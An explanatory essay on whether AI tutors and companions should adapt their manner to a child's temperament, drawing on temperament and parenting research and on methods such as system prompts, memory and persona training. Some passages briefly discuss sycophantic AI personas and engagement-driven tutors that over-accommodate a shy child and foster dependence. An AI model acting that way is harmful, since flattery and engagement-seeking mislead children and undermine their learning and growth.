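# Should AI tutors and companions adapt their personality to a child's temperament?

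## What it means for an AI to adapt its personality to a child

An AI tutor is a conversational program that teaches, and an AI companion is one that keeps up a social relationship with its user, however its maker markets it. Both now usually run on large language models, which can present the same information briskly or gently, with or without jokes. A developer can give every child the same manner or let the program vary it, so that a timid child gets a slower, gentler tutor than a boisterous child does. Few studies have tested this idea directly, so the debate relies on related evidence from families and classrooms, experiments with robots and chatbots, and products already on sale.

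Maya, a hypothetical nine-year-old, is shy and goes quiet after mistakes. On Monday, her maths tutor program asks her to work out 43 − 17. She subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column and types 34. The tutor marks the answer wrong. Maya types nothing for two minutes and then closes the program. When she returns on Tuesday, the tutor may have a record of this. It could offer an easier sum, use a softer tone from the start, or carry on as if nothing had happened. The right choice depends partly on why she went quiet.

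### Temperament

In psychology, temperament means early-appearing, fairly stable differences in how children react and regulate themselves. Rothbart (2012), in *Advances in Temperament*, traces these differences to biology but says that maturation and experience continue to shape them. Reactivity is how quickly and strongly a child's emotions, movements and attention respond to events, and how long the response takes to subside. Self-regulation is how the child steers those responses, by approaching something or backing away, paying attention to it or looking elsewhere, or making an effort to hold back.

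Rothbart's model sorts differences in temperament into three broad factors. Surgency covers pleasure, energy and approach, so a child high in it is active, sociable and fond of excitement. Negative affectivity covers fear, frustration, sadness and discomfort. Effortful control is the ability to focus and shift attention, resist impulses, and do things one would rather avoid. In children aged seven to ten, researchers using the *Temperament in Middle Childhood Questionnaire* also find a fourth factor, sociability or affiliation. It includes the desire for warmth and closeness, which the questionnaire's designers treat as independent of shyness, so a shy child may want company as much as any other child.

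Maya's shyness does not fit under a single factor. The questionnaire defines shyness as slow or inhibited approach when things are new or uncertain, which suggests low surgency. But Lengua, Gartstein and colleagues (2024), in *Temperament and Child Development in Context*, note that such inhibition usually comes with fear, which belongs to negative affectivity. Her silence after a mistake may have more to do with soothability, a separate scale that measures how quickly a child recovers from distress. So "shy" is a rough label for a program to act on. The program can't simply ask her, either. Simonds and Rothbart (2004) had children rate themselves on statements such as "I feel shy around new people", but later studies did not support the self-report form and its makers withdrew it.

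Personality is broader than temperament and, in Rothbart's account, also includes goals, values, habits of interpretation and ideas about oneself. Maya's wariness is part of her temperament, while a settled belief that she is bad at maths would be part of her wider personality, and a tutor might well affect the belief without affecting the wariness. Mood is narrower and temporary. Ability is separate from temperament, though observers easily confuse the two in a quiet child. *PATS* (Rooein, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a design for a tutor that takes account of students' personalities, points out that people often mistake quiet students for disengaged ones.

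Temperament is also less fixed than the word suggests. Lengua and colleagues put the correlation between measurements of temperament in neighbouring periods of childhood at roughly 0.30 to 0.50. Even at 0.50, the earlier measurement accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the later one, so a description of Maya at nine is a poor guide to her temperament at twelve.

### The personality of a program

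An AI's personality here means the consistent manner it shows, which need not involve feelings or an inner life. The Future of Privacy Forum's *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems* counts tone of voice, concise or elaborate style, and sometimes an entire backstory as part of personality. Smaller habits also count, such as laughing at the user's jokes, saying "I", or using an "uhm" to signal uncertainty. For a child's tutor, personality can also include pace, how much it talks, how much it praises and for what, and whether it describes itself as a program or as a friend.

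Here are three possible replies to Maya's 34.

| Manner | Reply |
|---|---|
| Plain | "34 isn't right. In the ones column you need 3 take away 7, so trade one ten for ten ones. What is 13 take away 7?" |
| Gentle | "That sum catches a lot of people, and there's no rush. In the ones column you need 3 take away 7, so trade one ten for ten ones. When you're ready, what is 13 take away 7?" |
| Playful | "Ooh, a sneaky one! In the ones column you need 3 take away 7, so raid the tens and trade one for ten ones. Quick, what is 13 take away 7?" |

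The maths is the same in all three replies, but the time pressure and the feedback differ. The tutor says outright that 34 is wrong only in the plain reply, and Maya has to work that out for herself in the other two. Softening a correction can make it less clear, and a designer who wants a gentle tutor has to guard against this.

In commercial chatbots, changing the personality can also change the content. OpenAI offers ChatGPT users a choice of personalities, with names such as Friendly, Efficient and Cynical, and says the choice does not alter what the program can do. Its sample answers on photosynthesis give the same science in different tones. In its samples of advice before a big presentation, however, the advice itself differs. The Efficient answer is to settle on one core message and repeat it, while the default answer is to take a slow breath and make eye contact.

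### How developers change a model's manner

The simplest method is to give the model a standing instruction, often called a system prompt. The developer places this text before the conversation, usually where the user can't see it. A developer could start with "Be patient, ask one question at a time, never hurry the child." The model uses the text when generating each reply, so its manner changes immediately.

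Persistent memory is the use of information from earlier conversations in later ones. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026, describes how ChatGPT's memory developed. In 2024 the program mainly stored what users explicitly asked it to remember. From 2025 a background process also compiled notes from past chats without being asked, and the 2026 version relies on that process much more heavily. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers. For Maya, such a process might produce the note "goes quiet after mistakes, prefers reassurance", even though neither she nor her parents typed it. The note would then shape the AI's first sentence to her on Tuesday, before she had made any mistakes that day.

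Further training changes the model itself. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models eleven personas. For each persona they wrote about ten first-person statements, for instance on using gentle humour. They trained each small model to imitate answers from a larger model that was instructed to follow the statements, and to avoid the answers it gave itself without those instructions. The small model then wrote reflections on its new character and held conversations with itself, and the team trained it on 12,000 of these texts. When the researchers tried to break the personas, the trained ones held up better than prompted ones, and the models showed little or no loss on standard tests of ability.

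Two of those personas matter for designers of children's AI because they show that some kinds of warmth are closer to flattery than others. The "loving" persona was gentle and validating, while the "flourishing" persona was candid and concerned for human welfare. Training on either one made the models less inclined to arrogance, but the flourishing version was less inclined to sycophancy than the loving one. Sycophancy here means flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of truth or their interests.

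In practice, training will mostly set the character that every child meets, and instructions and memory will adapt it to each child. A company could in principle train a separate variant for each child, but instructions and memory are cheaper and quicker.

### Teaching, manner and choice

Discussions of "personalised" tutors often conflate adapted teaching, adapted personality and settings chosen by a person. A program adapts its teaching when it gives Maya an easier sum or splits a subtraction into smaller steps. It adapts its personality when it gives her the same sum in a softer voice. Strictly, adaptation is a change that the system makes by itself, in response to what it has recorded or inferred about the child, so it doesn't include Maya's mother selecting "gentle" from a menu.

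The Future of Privacy Forum distinguishes personalisation, meaning features that adjust to an individual user's preferences, behaviour, history or context, from personality, meaning the system's human-like traits. Either can exist without the other. A cartoon owl that is equally jolly with every child has a personality but no personalisation. A program with no personality, which always uses the same flat tone, can still personalise Maya's lessons by picking her next exercise from her past errors. The dispute is about systems that combine the two, and the Forum expects this overlap to grow as companies tailor a companion's personality to its user.

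Teaching and manner are hard to separate in practice. Rooein and colleagues compiled 17 teaching strategies from educational research and assigned them to high and low levels of five adult-style personality traits. They recommend encouragement and dialogue built around choices for reluctant, hesitant students; structured instruction and treating errors as normal for anxious students; and role-play and a friendly tone for talkative students. Structured instruction is teaching and a friendly tone is manner, but telling a student that "mistakes help us grow" is both. Human teachers preferred the resulting conversations with simulated eight- and nine-year-olds, but they judged teaching and manner together, so designers can't tell from this preference whether the tone made a difference.

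An AI may do little of either sort of adaptation unless it is deliberately designed to. The same team read 281 chat logs from an Italian secondary school where students used a GPT-based tutor for their essays. The tutor mostly just answered questions, whatever the student's personality.

Users and parents can control some of an AI's adaptation through settings. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes a menu where users set warmth or enthusiasm to more, default or less. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can decide whether ChatGPT draws on saved memories, which it does by default where the setting is available, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. That setting gives parents control over one source of adaptation but doesn't let them choose ChatGPT's manner. Children can match a character to their own temperament in some companion apps, which let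 the user make it shy or talkative (Firmino and Vosloo, 2025, *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots*).

### Which way to adapt

Matching means giving the AI a personality like the child's. Maya would get a quiet tutor with short replies and no exclamation marks. Complementing means giving it a contrasting one, so Maya would get a talkative, confident tutor that fills the silences and keeps the conversation going. A designer might match Maya's personality, hoping to put her at ease, or complement it, believing that a quiet child and a quiet tutor would say little to each other.

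A designer can also have the tutor start by comforting the child and then ask for more in small steps. After a mistake, the tutor might offer Maya two answers to choose between. A few days later it would ask for the answer, and some weeks after that it would ask her to explain how she got it. Rooein and colleagues' advice for hesitant learners is similar, since it uses choices to reduce pressure while gradually drawing the student into expressing more. The tutor has to detect when the child is ready and then ask for more, which is harder to build than a gentle tone.

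Literally matching a child's temperament quickly becomes absurd. One of Maiya and colleagues' eleven personas is a "remorseful" assistant that is timid, apologizes too much and constantly seeks reassurance. An exact match for an anxious child would be roughly like this, and no sensible teacher would behave that way. An impulsive tutor for an impulsive child would be no better. Matching is most plausible for surgency, where it means adjusting pace and energy, and least plausible for fear or weak effortful control, where the child needs a steadier tutor or companion. Psychologists use the term "goodness of fit" for how well a child's surroundings suit her temperament and abilities, which doesn't require the AI to have a similar temperament.

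### The case for and against

The case for adapting starts from the point that the same manner affects different children differently. Rothbart cites the researcher Sibylle Escalona's idea that children experience events only as their own nervous systems filter them, so an adult's vigorous play may delight one child and distress another. On that view, Maya and a bolder classmate would experience being told "34 isn't right" quite differently. A good teacher adjusts to this but has a whole class to attend to, while a tutoring program can wait two minutes for Maya without keeping anyone else waiting. Developers can't avoid the issue by building a tutor with no personality. The Foundation for American Innovation argues in *The Best AI Has a Personality* (2026) that almost every deployed language model has a persona, and that a well-made one protects children because warmth and patience can hold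 a pupil's attention without manipulative hooks. If Maya's tutor will have a personality anyway, it should be one she can bear to be wrong in front of. Şahin, of the Technical University of Munich, raises the further hope that shy children might use such systems to practise social skills.

One argument against adaptation is that Maya never has to adjust to a tutor that always suits her. Other people will not wait two minutes or phrase every correction kindly, and Firmino, who studied more than a hundred companion apps, warns that unconditional acceptance can hinder life skills that children learn through frustration and disagreement. Adaptation may also foster dependence, because a shy child who wants closeness could find it easiest to get from a program. Psychologists call this kind of one-sided bond a parasocial relationship. The program may also be wrong about Maya. If it mistakes one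 tired Monday for a timid temperament and stops asking hard questions, it never collects the answers that would correct the mistake, and Maya may come to underestimate herself. The company also has its own interests. The Future of Privacy Forum observes that providers know personalisation can lengthen sessions and raise engagement, and that remembered details can give users the false impression that a system understands and cares for them. A company that adjusts a tutor's manner to keep children using it longer will count Maya's growing attachment as an improvement, whether or not she has learned to subtract.

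## The New York Longitudinal Study and the idea of fit

The idea of goodness of fit comes from the New York Longitudinal Study, which the psychiatrists Alexander Thomas and Stella Chess began in the mid-1950s. At the time, many psychiatrists attributed a disturbed child's troubles to the parents, especially the mother. Thomas and Chess kept seeing cases that this view could not explain. Some severely disturbed children came from ordinary homes, while some children from chaotic homes were untroubled. Domineering parents might make one child anxious and submissive and another defiant. In *The Origin of Personality*, Thomas, Chess and Birch (1970) argued that the missing factor was the child's own temperament.

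### Following 141 children

The researchers recruited 85 families with 141 children. To avoid class differences, they chose mostly highly educated parents who worked in the professions or business. Interviewers first questioned the parents when a baby was two or three months old and returned at regular intervals. They asked what the child had done in particular situations and tried to keep the parents' interpretations out of the answers. Trained observers checked the descriptions independently. The team also collected teachers' accounts, gave the children psychological tests, and arranged a psychiatric examination for any child who seemed disturbed. After 14 years, only four families had dropped out.

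From the interviews the team rated each child high, medium or low on nine dimensions. The examples below come from parents' descriptions of ten-year-olds.

| Dimension | Towards one end | Towards the other |
|---|---|---|
| Activity level | Can't sit still for homework | Likes chess and reading |
| Regularity | Eats only at mealtimes | Falls asleep at a different hour each night |
| Approach or withdrawal | Goes off to camp happily | Is very homesick for the first days of camp |
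| Adaptability | Is homesick at first, then likes camp | Doesn't settle with a new teacher |
| Sensory threshold | Adjusts the shower until it is exactly right | Never complains when ill |
| Intensity | Tears up a page of homework over one mistake | Quietly corrects a mistake in a model plane |
| Mood | Enjoys new accomplishments | Cries over a homework problem |
| Distractibility | Needs silence to do homework | Reads with the television blaring |
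| Persistence | Reads for two hours before bed | Never finishes a book |

Homesickness at camp appears under two dimensions, withdrawal, which is a child's first reaction to something new, and adaptability, which is how the child changes over the following days. Maya, the shy nine-year-old, might be slow to start with a new tutor but still settle quickly.

The ratings tended to cluster into three groups. About 40 per cent of the children were "easy": regular, cheerful, and quick to accept new food, people and routines. About 10 per cent were "difficult": irregular, intense, often in a bad mood, and slow to accept anything new. Another 15 per cent were "slow to warm up"; they also drew back from new things, but quietly, and their families often called them shy. The remaining 35 per cent had mixtures of traits that fitted no group, so a program that sorted children into these three types would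 have no instructions for about a third of them.

By 1970, 42 of the 141 children had behaviour problems that called for psychiatric attention. About 70 per cent of the difficult children had such problems, compared with 18 per cent of the easy ones. But there were four times as many easy children, so each group had about ten children with problems. Although a difficult temperament greatly raised the risk, most of the children with problems did not have a difficult temperament.

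The team wrote in 1970 that temperament tended to persist in most children, but their later figures gave this weaker support. In *The New York Longitudinal Study*, Thomas and Chess (1986) reported that activity level was the only dimension with significant correlations between every pair of years from the first to the fifth, and its correlation between the first and fifth years was only 0.18. For approach or withdrawal, the dimension closest to shyness, that correlation was −0.03. Crude measurement was probably part of the reason. Reviewing research on continuity, McDevitt (1986) found one-year correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 in later studies that used better questionnaires with children aged three to seven. The median fell to 0.42 over an average of four and a half years.

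### Demands a child can meet

Thomas and Chess found no single pattern of upbringing that predicted how all the children would turn out. From the case histories, they concluded that a child developed well when the demands and expectations of the environment suited the child's temperament and other characteristics. They called this goodness of fit, and wrote that it "does not imply an absence of stress and conflict". They thought stress was constructive if the child could handle it and harmful only beyond that point.

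Bobby was one of the slow-to-warm-up children. His parents dropped any new food from his diet if he let it dribble from his mouth, and they kept him at home when he backed away from other children at the playground. By the age of ten he lived mainly on hamburgers, apple sauce and medium-boiled eggs, and he played alone. His parents had removed almost every demand that went against his temperament, and Thomas and colleagues presented the case as a failure. They thought a child like Bobby needs to go at his own pace but also needs encouragement and chances to try new things.

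An adult can also be a good fit for a child without resembling them. Carl had one of the most extreme difficult temperaments in the study, and his father had an easy one. The father enjoyed the boy's "lusty" ways, saw that he reacted badly to anything new, and waited for him to adapt. Carl still took piano lessons, which he hated at first and later loved. By adolescence he seemed easy, but his old reactions returned within weeks of starting college, where the place, the work and the people were all new at once. He dropped several extracurricular activities, cut down his social life and made himself study, then took on more as he adapted. Thomas and Chess also describe a mother who did resemble her child. She responded to tantrums with intense outbursts of her own, which only reinforced the child's behavior.

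A good fit in one setting can leave a child badly prepared for another. Isobel was an easy child whose parents prized individuality and self-expression, and she adapted to them so well that at school she resisted her teacher's instructions and her classmates' choice of games. The team advised her parents to keep encouraging her individuality but also to teach her to join in. Within six months she was doing well.

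Thomas and colleagues advised teachers to be patient with a slow-to-warm-up pupil, repeating a task until it becomes familiar, and to give a restless pupil errands to run. They also said that a pupil who is easily distracted and gives up quickly does badly when the teacher asks for little. Keogh points out in *Temperament and Children's Behavior and Adjustment* that teachers have temperaments too, and that a reserved teacher may find an energetic child troublesome.

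### The same temperament in other surroundings

If outcomes depend on fit, the same temperament should lead to different results where adults expect different things. Thomas and Chess also studied working-class Puerto Rican families. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Temperament Culture and Environment* reports that the white middle-class parents were more likely than the Puerto Rican parents to describe behaviour problems before age nine, and suggests that starting preschool early may be one reason. This is weak evidence for fit, because the families also differed in income, schooling and many other ways, and parents with different expectations may describe the same behaviour differently. Thomas and Chess accepted that "difficult" partly described what the middle-class parents in their study found hard to manage, and that families with other routines might find the same child easier.

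deVries (1984) describes a starker case in *Temperament and infant mortality among the Masai of East Africa*. The study followed a group of easy infants and a group of difficult infants during the drought of 1974. Based on Western studies, deVries expected more deaths among the difficult infants, but more of the easy ones died. deVries thought that feeding practices and attitudes to child-rearing were among the factors that influenced survival. According to LibreTexts, the more demanding infants were more likely to get fed. So loud crying, which wears out parents in New York, may have helped infants survive a famine. But deVries proposed this explanation only after the original prediction had failed, and survival in a drought has little in common with progress at school.

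### Two routes to a conscience

Grazyna Kochanska, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, tested a more precise claim. She wanted to know how small children come to follow rules when nobody is watching, and whether this happens in the same way for fearful and fearless children.

Her team measured fearfulness and conscience mainly by watching children. *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation* (Kochanska and Aksan, 2006) explains that the team judged fearfulness by how toddlers reacted to unfamiliar, slightly threatening people and objects. To measure conscience, they left a child alone with attractive things that the parent had forbidden, or with a game the child could win only by cheating. In another test, the researchers rigged a treasured object to come apart in the child's hands. They recorded signs of guilt, then brought back a "repaired" copy and reassured the child.

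*Children's Temperament, Mothers' Discipline, and Security of Attachment* (Kochanska, 1995) studied 103 toddlers and found that the relatively fearful ones had taken rules to heart more when their mothers used gentle discipline, with little threat or force. Among the relatively fearless toddlers, taking rules to heart was linked instead to a secure attachment to the mother. *Multiple Pathways to Conscience for Children With Different Temperaments* (Kochanska, 1997) followed the children to the ages of four and five. For those who had been fearful toddlers, gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience at four. For those who had been fearless, a secure attachment and a responsive mother predicted it at four and, less clearly, at five.

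Kochanska argues that a fearful child who hears a mild reproach feels just enough apprehension to remember the rule. The same reproach barely registers with a fearless child. A parent could get a reaction by being harsher, but the child would then be angry and less willing to adopt the rule. A fearless child therefore needs another motive, the wish to cooperate with someone they like and trust. If this is right, it is a mistake to try to balance a bold child's temperament with a strict adult.

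The explanation has some independent support. Kochanska's group found the same pattern when they measured fearfulness by electrical changes in the skin instead of by behaviour. Temperament also does not seem to prevent many fearless children from forming a secure attachment. *Attachment and Temperament*, a meta-analysis, put the link between temperament and attachment security at only 0.14 of a standard deviation. But nobody assigned mothers to a style of discipline, and mothers also pass on genes to their children, so the correlations can't establish that the parenting caused the difference. Kochanska, Aksan and Joy (2007) studied two more samples in *Children's Fearfulness as a Moderator of Parenting in Early Socialization*. A positive relationship with the mother again predicted good outcomes for relatively fearless children, but they found no such effect for fathers. The interactions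 between temperament and parenting also appeared only in measurements from the second year of life.

Outside the laboratory, fearless children may get the opposite of what Kochanska's work recommends. *Fearlessness as an Underlying Mechanism Leading to Conduct Problems* followed 2,467 Spanish children over five years and found that early fearlessness led to less positive parenting and more punishment, which contributed to later conduct problems.

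### More vulnerable, or more sensitive?

Kochanska's work suggests that different children need different kinds of care. Other researchers ask whether some children are more affected by the care they get, and they have proposed three rival accounts. In the diathesis-stress account, some children are especially vulnerable to bad care but respond to good care like anyone else. In the vantage sensitivity account, some children gain more from good care but don't suffer more from bad care. In the differential susceptibility account, the children whom harsh parents harm most are also those whom kind parents help most. Jarrett (2016), in *Some children are extra sensitive to parenting style, bad and good*, explains differential susceptibility with the popular image of orchids, which wither or flourish depending on their treatment, and dandelions, which manage almost anywhere.

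The largest test, *Differences in sensitivity to parenting depending on child temperament* (Slagt and colleagues, 2016), is a meta-analysis of 235 effect sizes from 105 samples in 84 longitudinal studies of children up to the age of 18. Children with difficult temperaments suffered more from negative parenting than easy children did and also benefited more from positive parenting. This held for behaviour problems and for social and cognitive competence, and according to Jarrett the benefits were about as large as the harms. The result favours differential susceptibility. For negative emotionality alone, however, the pattern appeared only when researchers had measured the trait in infancy. Surgency and effortful control made no consistent difference.

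Individual studies don't all agree. Slagt's earlier study, *Differential Susceptibility in Middle Childhood* (2015), found that highly negative children became less kind and helpful when parents were harsh, which looks like plain vulnerability. *Early Childhood Temperamental Trajectories following Very Preterm Birth* reports no interaction between difficult temperament and three measures of parenting style. Nearly all of this research also has a weakness that Jarrett points out. It compares different children in different homes, because no one can ethically give the same child harsh parents and then kind ones.

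Programmes that coach parents come closer to a real test, since they change the care a child receives. *Child Temperament as a Moderator of Promoting First Relationships Intervention Effects* cites Hepworth and colleagues, who found that one such programme, Attachment and Biobehavioral Catch-up, had larger benefits for more reactive infants. This supports the claim that sensitive children gain more from good care, though it can't show whether they also suffer more from bad care.

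The difference between needing *more* good care and needing *different* care is crucial for designers. If Maya is merely more sensitive than her classmates, the sensible response is to build one calm, clear and patient tutor for everybody, without adapting its personality, and to check its effects on children like her with particular care. Only a result like Kochanska's, where the helpful treatment changes with temperament, supports giving different children tutors with different manners, and she found it for conscience in toddlers, not for arithmetic at nine. The null result for surgency doesn't show whether a lively child learns more from a lively tutor, because the studies that Slagt and colleagues combined compared good parenting with bad.

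### Is fit circular?

Thomas and Chess developed their idea of fit from life stories whose outcomes they already knew. Carl flourished, so his father's patience counted as good fit, but the same patience might have counted as indulgence if Carl had become a recluse. When people recognise good fit only by its good results, it can't explain those results. Some later definitions have the same problem. *Temperamental Constellations and School Readiness* defines goodness of fit as the extent to which a caregiver consistently gives "appropriate developmental support" for the child's temperamental needs. This definition already includes the judgement that the support is appropriate, which is what a study would have to show.

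A researcher can avoid circular reasoning by naming the temperament, the treatment and the expected result in advance and measuring each separately. Kochanska did this, assessing fearfulness and discipline when the children were toddlers and using different tasks to assess conscience a year or more later. deVries also made a prediction, but when it failed, the idea of fit could explain the opposite result just as easily. That is a reason to treat the Masai study as more an illustration of the idea than a test of it.

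A tutor's designer could likewise predict that shy nine-year-olds who get two answers to choose from after a mistake will attempt more unaided sums a month later than shy ones who get the ordinary prompt, and that bold children will show a smaller difference or none. Without the comparison with bold children, the designer would learn only that offering a choice of answers is a good idea. And if a company took longer sessions as proof of good fit, its reasoning would be circular again.

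### From parents to a program

The practical advice is the easiest part to apply to an AI tutor. A tutor can slow down, warn a child that a new kind of problem is coming, and return to it several times. A program may even be better at this than a tired adult, because it doesn't lose its temper with a difficult child. Parents tend to respond harshly to children who are often angry or upset, according to *Examining the Relationships Between Parenting Practices, Children's Temperament*. But *Child negative emotionality and parenting from infancy to preschool*, a 2007 meta-analysis of 62 studies with 7,613 mother-child pairs, found generally small associations between children's negative emotionality and parenting. More negative children got less supportive parenting in poorer families but more supportive parenting in better-off ones.

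The program could easily make the same mistake as Bobby's parents, though. If the developer has set it to minimise early exits, it will offer Maya easier sums, she will stay longer, and the records will seem to show that the adjustment worked. Bobby's parents could at least see him playing alone, but the program has only Maya's session records.

A tutor also sees a child in very few situations. Grace, another child in the New York study, was happy at school from the third grade on, but became acutely anxious at ten when she moved to a large, formal school. Her parents were baffled until the researchers checked her history and found that she had reacted the same way to new situations in infancy, kindergarten and the first two grades. The family had forgotten this. A tutor's long-term records might help in a case like this, but only if they covered the right situations. *Integrative perspectives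 on the person-context interplay through the lens of temperament* describes research in which preschoolers' negative reactions made a distinct contribution to their social functioning in new settings but not in routine ones. A tutor that worked with Grace only on familiar exercises in the fourth grade could reasonably have recorded her as an easy child.

The relationship is the hardest thing to transfer to a program. Kochanska's fearless toddlers did well when they had a secure, responsive bond with a mother who had looked after them since birth and whose feelings and behaviour they could affect. A friendly tone reproduces very little of that. In the one sample where Kochanska and colleagues could compare both parents, the benefit for fearless children did not extend to their bond with their fathers, so there is little basis for expecting it from a program that a child starts using at nine.

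## Inhibited children and the cost of too much accommodation

Bobby, whose parents kept him away from whatever he shrank from, was a single case, but other psychologists have since followed many children like him. They call this temperament behavioural inhibition, meaning wariness of unfamiliar people and situations and withdrawal from them. A patient, undemanding AI seems kindest for these children, but they are also the ones researchers have studied most closely for signs that protection can backfire.

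### How researchers identify inhibited children

Cynthia García-Coll and Jerome Kagan coined the term "behavioral inhibition" to describe toddlers who became watchful and held back from anything new, as Politte-Corn, Myruski and Buss (2026) recount in *Peer and familial influences on the association between behavioral inhibition and trajectories*. Kagan's group at Harvard observed how large numbers of young children reacted to unfamiliar people, rooms and objects. The researchers picked out the children who were consistently timid or consistently bold at 21 or 31 months, and followed both groups.

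The group then looked for earlier signs in *Infant Predictors of Inhibited and Uninhibited Profiles*, which tested 94 babies at four months. Babies who moved a lot and cried often when stimulated were more fearful of unfamiliar events at nine and fourteen months than babies who did little of either. A four-month-old has had little time to learn shyness, so the result suggests that some shyness is present from the start.

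Most later studies rely on questionnaires in which parents rate statements such as "Approaches new situations or activities very hesitantly". Researchers often classify children with the top 15 or 20 per cent of scores as inhibited, so the common estimate that 15 to 20 per cent of children are inhibited partly reflects this cutoff.

Inhibition persists in some children and fades in others. *Early anxiety prevention through a live, online group-based parenting program* (Komrij, Scheper and colleagues, 2026) describes its stability as moderate. In one of Kagan's studies, about 46 per cent of the infants who reacted very fearfully to new things had symptoms of anxiety at age seven.

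The main worry is social anxiety disorder, a fear of other people's judgement strong enough to disrupt someone's life. A meta-analysis by Clauss and Blackford linked inhibition to a more than sevenfold increase in risk, according to *Selective Mutism and Its Relations to Social Anxiety Disorder*. Politte-Corn and colleagues cite the same meta-analysis as showing that over 40 per cent of inhibited children develop the disorder as adolescents. They also cite a lower estimate of 3.79 times the usual odds, but its margin of error runs from 1.18 to 12.12. All these figures suggest that inhibition is a serious risk, yet more than half of inhibited children never develop the disorder. The link may be somewhat inflated because questionnaires on inhibition and on social anxiety cover similar behaviour.

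### Protective parents and intrusive ones

Psychologists trying to explain why many inhibited children do well and others don't have mostly looked at parents. In *The Development of Behavioral Inhibition*, Arcus (1991) selected infants who had reacted very strongly or very weakly to new sights, sounds and smells at four months, and filmed them at home with their mothers five times before they were fourteen months old. Arcus then tested the children's fearfulness in a laboratory. The highly reactive infants were more likely to become inhibited if their mothers responded very readily to fretting early in the first year and set limits indirectly later in the year. Arcus had predicted this, on the theory that small frustrations give a baby the chance to learn to cope.

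Rubin, Burgess and Hastings (2002), in *Stability and Social–Behavioral Consequences of Toddlers’ Inhibited Temperament and Parenting Behaviors*, observed 108 toddlers with their mothers and with other toddlers. About two years later, they observed 88 of the children again, at age four, with children they didn't know. Toddlers who had been wary of their peers were still reticent at four if their mothers often took over or made derisive comments. If the mothers did neither, early wariness of peers did not predict reticence at four.

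Taking over and mocking are very different from comforting, so the two studies seem to find harm in opposite kinds of parenting. *Parenting as a Moderator of the Relation Between Child Inhibited Temperament* (Aaron, Caley and Kiel, 2024) offers a way to reconcile them. An overprotective parent keeps the child away from a stranger, while an overcontrolling parent pushes her forward and tells her what to say. Neither lets her discover that she can manage by herself. If that is right, a designer can't fix an overprotective AI by making it nag a shy child to go and find friends.

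The overall evidence is patchy. Aaron and colleagues found ten articles with 39 tests of whether parenting altered the link between early inhibition and later anxiety. In some tests, overprotection appeared to strengthen the link with symptoms of social anxiety, but there was little sign that parenting affected the link with anxiety disorders. Three articles covered the same 202 Australian children, followed to age twelve at most, and only one of their 14 tests gave a significant result. Nearly all the families in the review were white and middle-class. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a frightened child prompts her parents to protect her, and the protection may then increase the fear.

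### How relief feeds avoidance

Suppose a classmate invites Maya to a birthday party. By Saturday morning she feels sick and says she can't go. Her mother rings to make an excuse, and within minutes Maya feels better. That relief rewards her for staying home, so next time she asks to stay home sooner and more urgently. She has also missed the chance to learn that the party was bearable, or that the worst of the fear would have passed soon after she arrived. Her mother feels relieved too, which makes her more likely to give in again.

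Psychologists call what the mother did accommodation, which means changing a situation or routine so that a child doesn't have to face what distresses her. It is an ordinary kindness and does little harm once. Repeating it causes trouble because each escape makes the next one more tempting, and the child doesn't learn whether her fear is justified.

In this account, the problem is accommodation, not warmth. Politte-Corn and colleagues distinguish emotional engagement, such as listening and sympathising, from emotional guidance, which helps a young person cope with the difficulty. They suggest that high engagement without guidance may be bad for anxious adolescents. In their own study of 150 young people, inhibited girls tended to feel less supported by their families, and feeling less supported was in turn linked to more social anxiety. Maya's mother could sympathise just as warmly and still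 take her to the party for half an hour.

The half-hour visit is an example of gradual exposure, the standard way to interrupt the sequence. A child faces what she fears in manageable steps and repeats each step before trying a harder one. Maya might start by saying hello to a neighbour with her mother beside her, and work up to an afternoon at a classmate's house.

### Teaching parents to step back

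Several trials have taught parents to accommodate less and then assessed the children. The best-studied programme is Cool Little Kids, from the Australian psychologist Ronald Rapee and his colleagues. Parents of inhibited preschoolers attend six group sessions without their children. They learn how anxiety works, plan gradual exposure, and practise being less protective and less harsh. They also work on their own worries.

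Bayer, Prendergast and colleagues, in *Cool Little Kids translational trial to prevent internalising*, describe two early trials by Rapee's group and a much larger one of their own. They sent a short questionnaire to parents through 307 preschools in Melbourne, recruited 545 families with an inhibited four-year-old, and offered the Cool Little Kids course to about half of them at random. The other families could use any local services they found. Bayer, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Follow-up of the Cool Little Kids translational trial into middle childhood*, checked on the children in three successive years between the ages of seven and ten. The table gives the share of children with an anxiety disorder.

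| Trial | Time of check | Course | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapee's first trial (146 children) | Age 5 | 50% | 64% |
| | Age 7 | 40% | 69% |
| Children with an anxious parent (71 children) | After 6 months | 53% | 93% |
| Melbourne (545 children) | Age 5 | 44% | 50% |
| | Age 6 | 38% | 43% |
| | Ages 7 to 10, first year | 43% | 41% |
| | Ages 7 to 10, second year | 40% | 36% |
| | Ages 7 to 10, third year | 27% | 30% |

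The early results are impressive, but none of the Melbourne differences in the table is statistically significant. The course did reduce symptoms for a while. At age six, the average anxiety score was 36 in the course group and 39 in the comparison group. By middle childhood this difference had disappeared, except perhaps among children with anxious parents.

One possible reason is that Rapee's first trial chose its children more strictly, using intensive laboratory observation as well as a questionnaire, according to *The Cool Little Kids randomised controlled trial*. Another is that the Melbourne course may hardly have changed how parents behaved. Bayer and colleagues found no difference in parenting practices between the two groups when the children were six, or again in middle childhood, and they suspect that too few parents participated fully. The Melbourne trial is therefore good evidence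 that offering a course to a whole city has little lasting effect, but much weaker evidence about what happens when parents do stop accommodating.

The newest trial's results fall in between. Komrij and colleagues randomly assigned the parents of 148 inhibited Dutch children, aged three to six, to a live online version of the course or to a general parenting book. Parents who took the course reported less anxiety in their children than parents who got the book, by 0.35 of a standard deviation straight afterwards and 0.46 six months later. After a year the difference was 0.31 and no longer statistically significant. The difference in social anxiety, the kind most relevant to inhibited children, wasn't significant at any point. All these ratings came from the parents, who knew whether they had taken the course or received the book.

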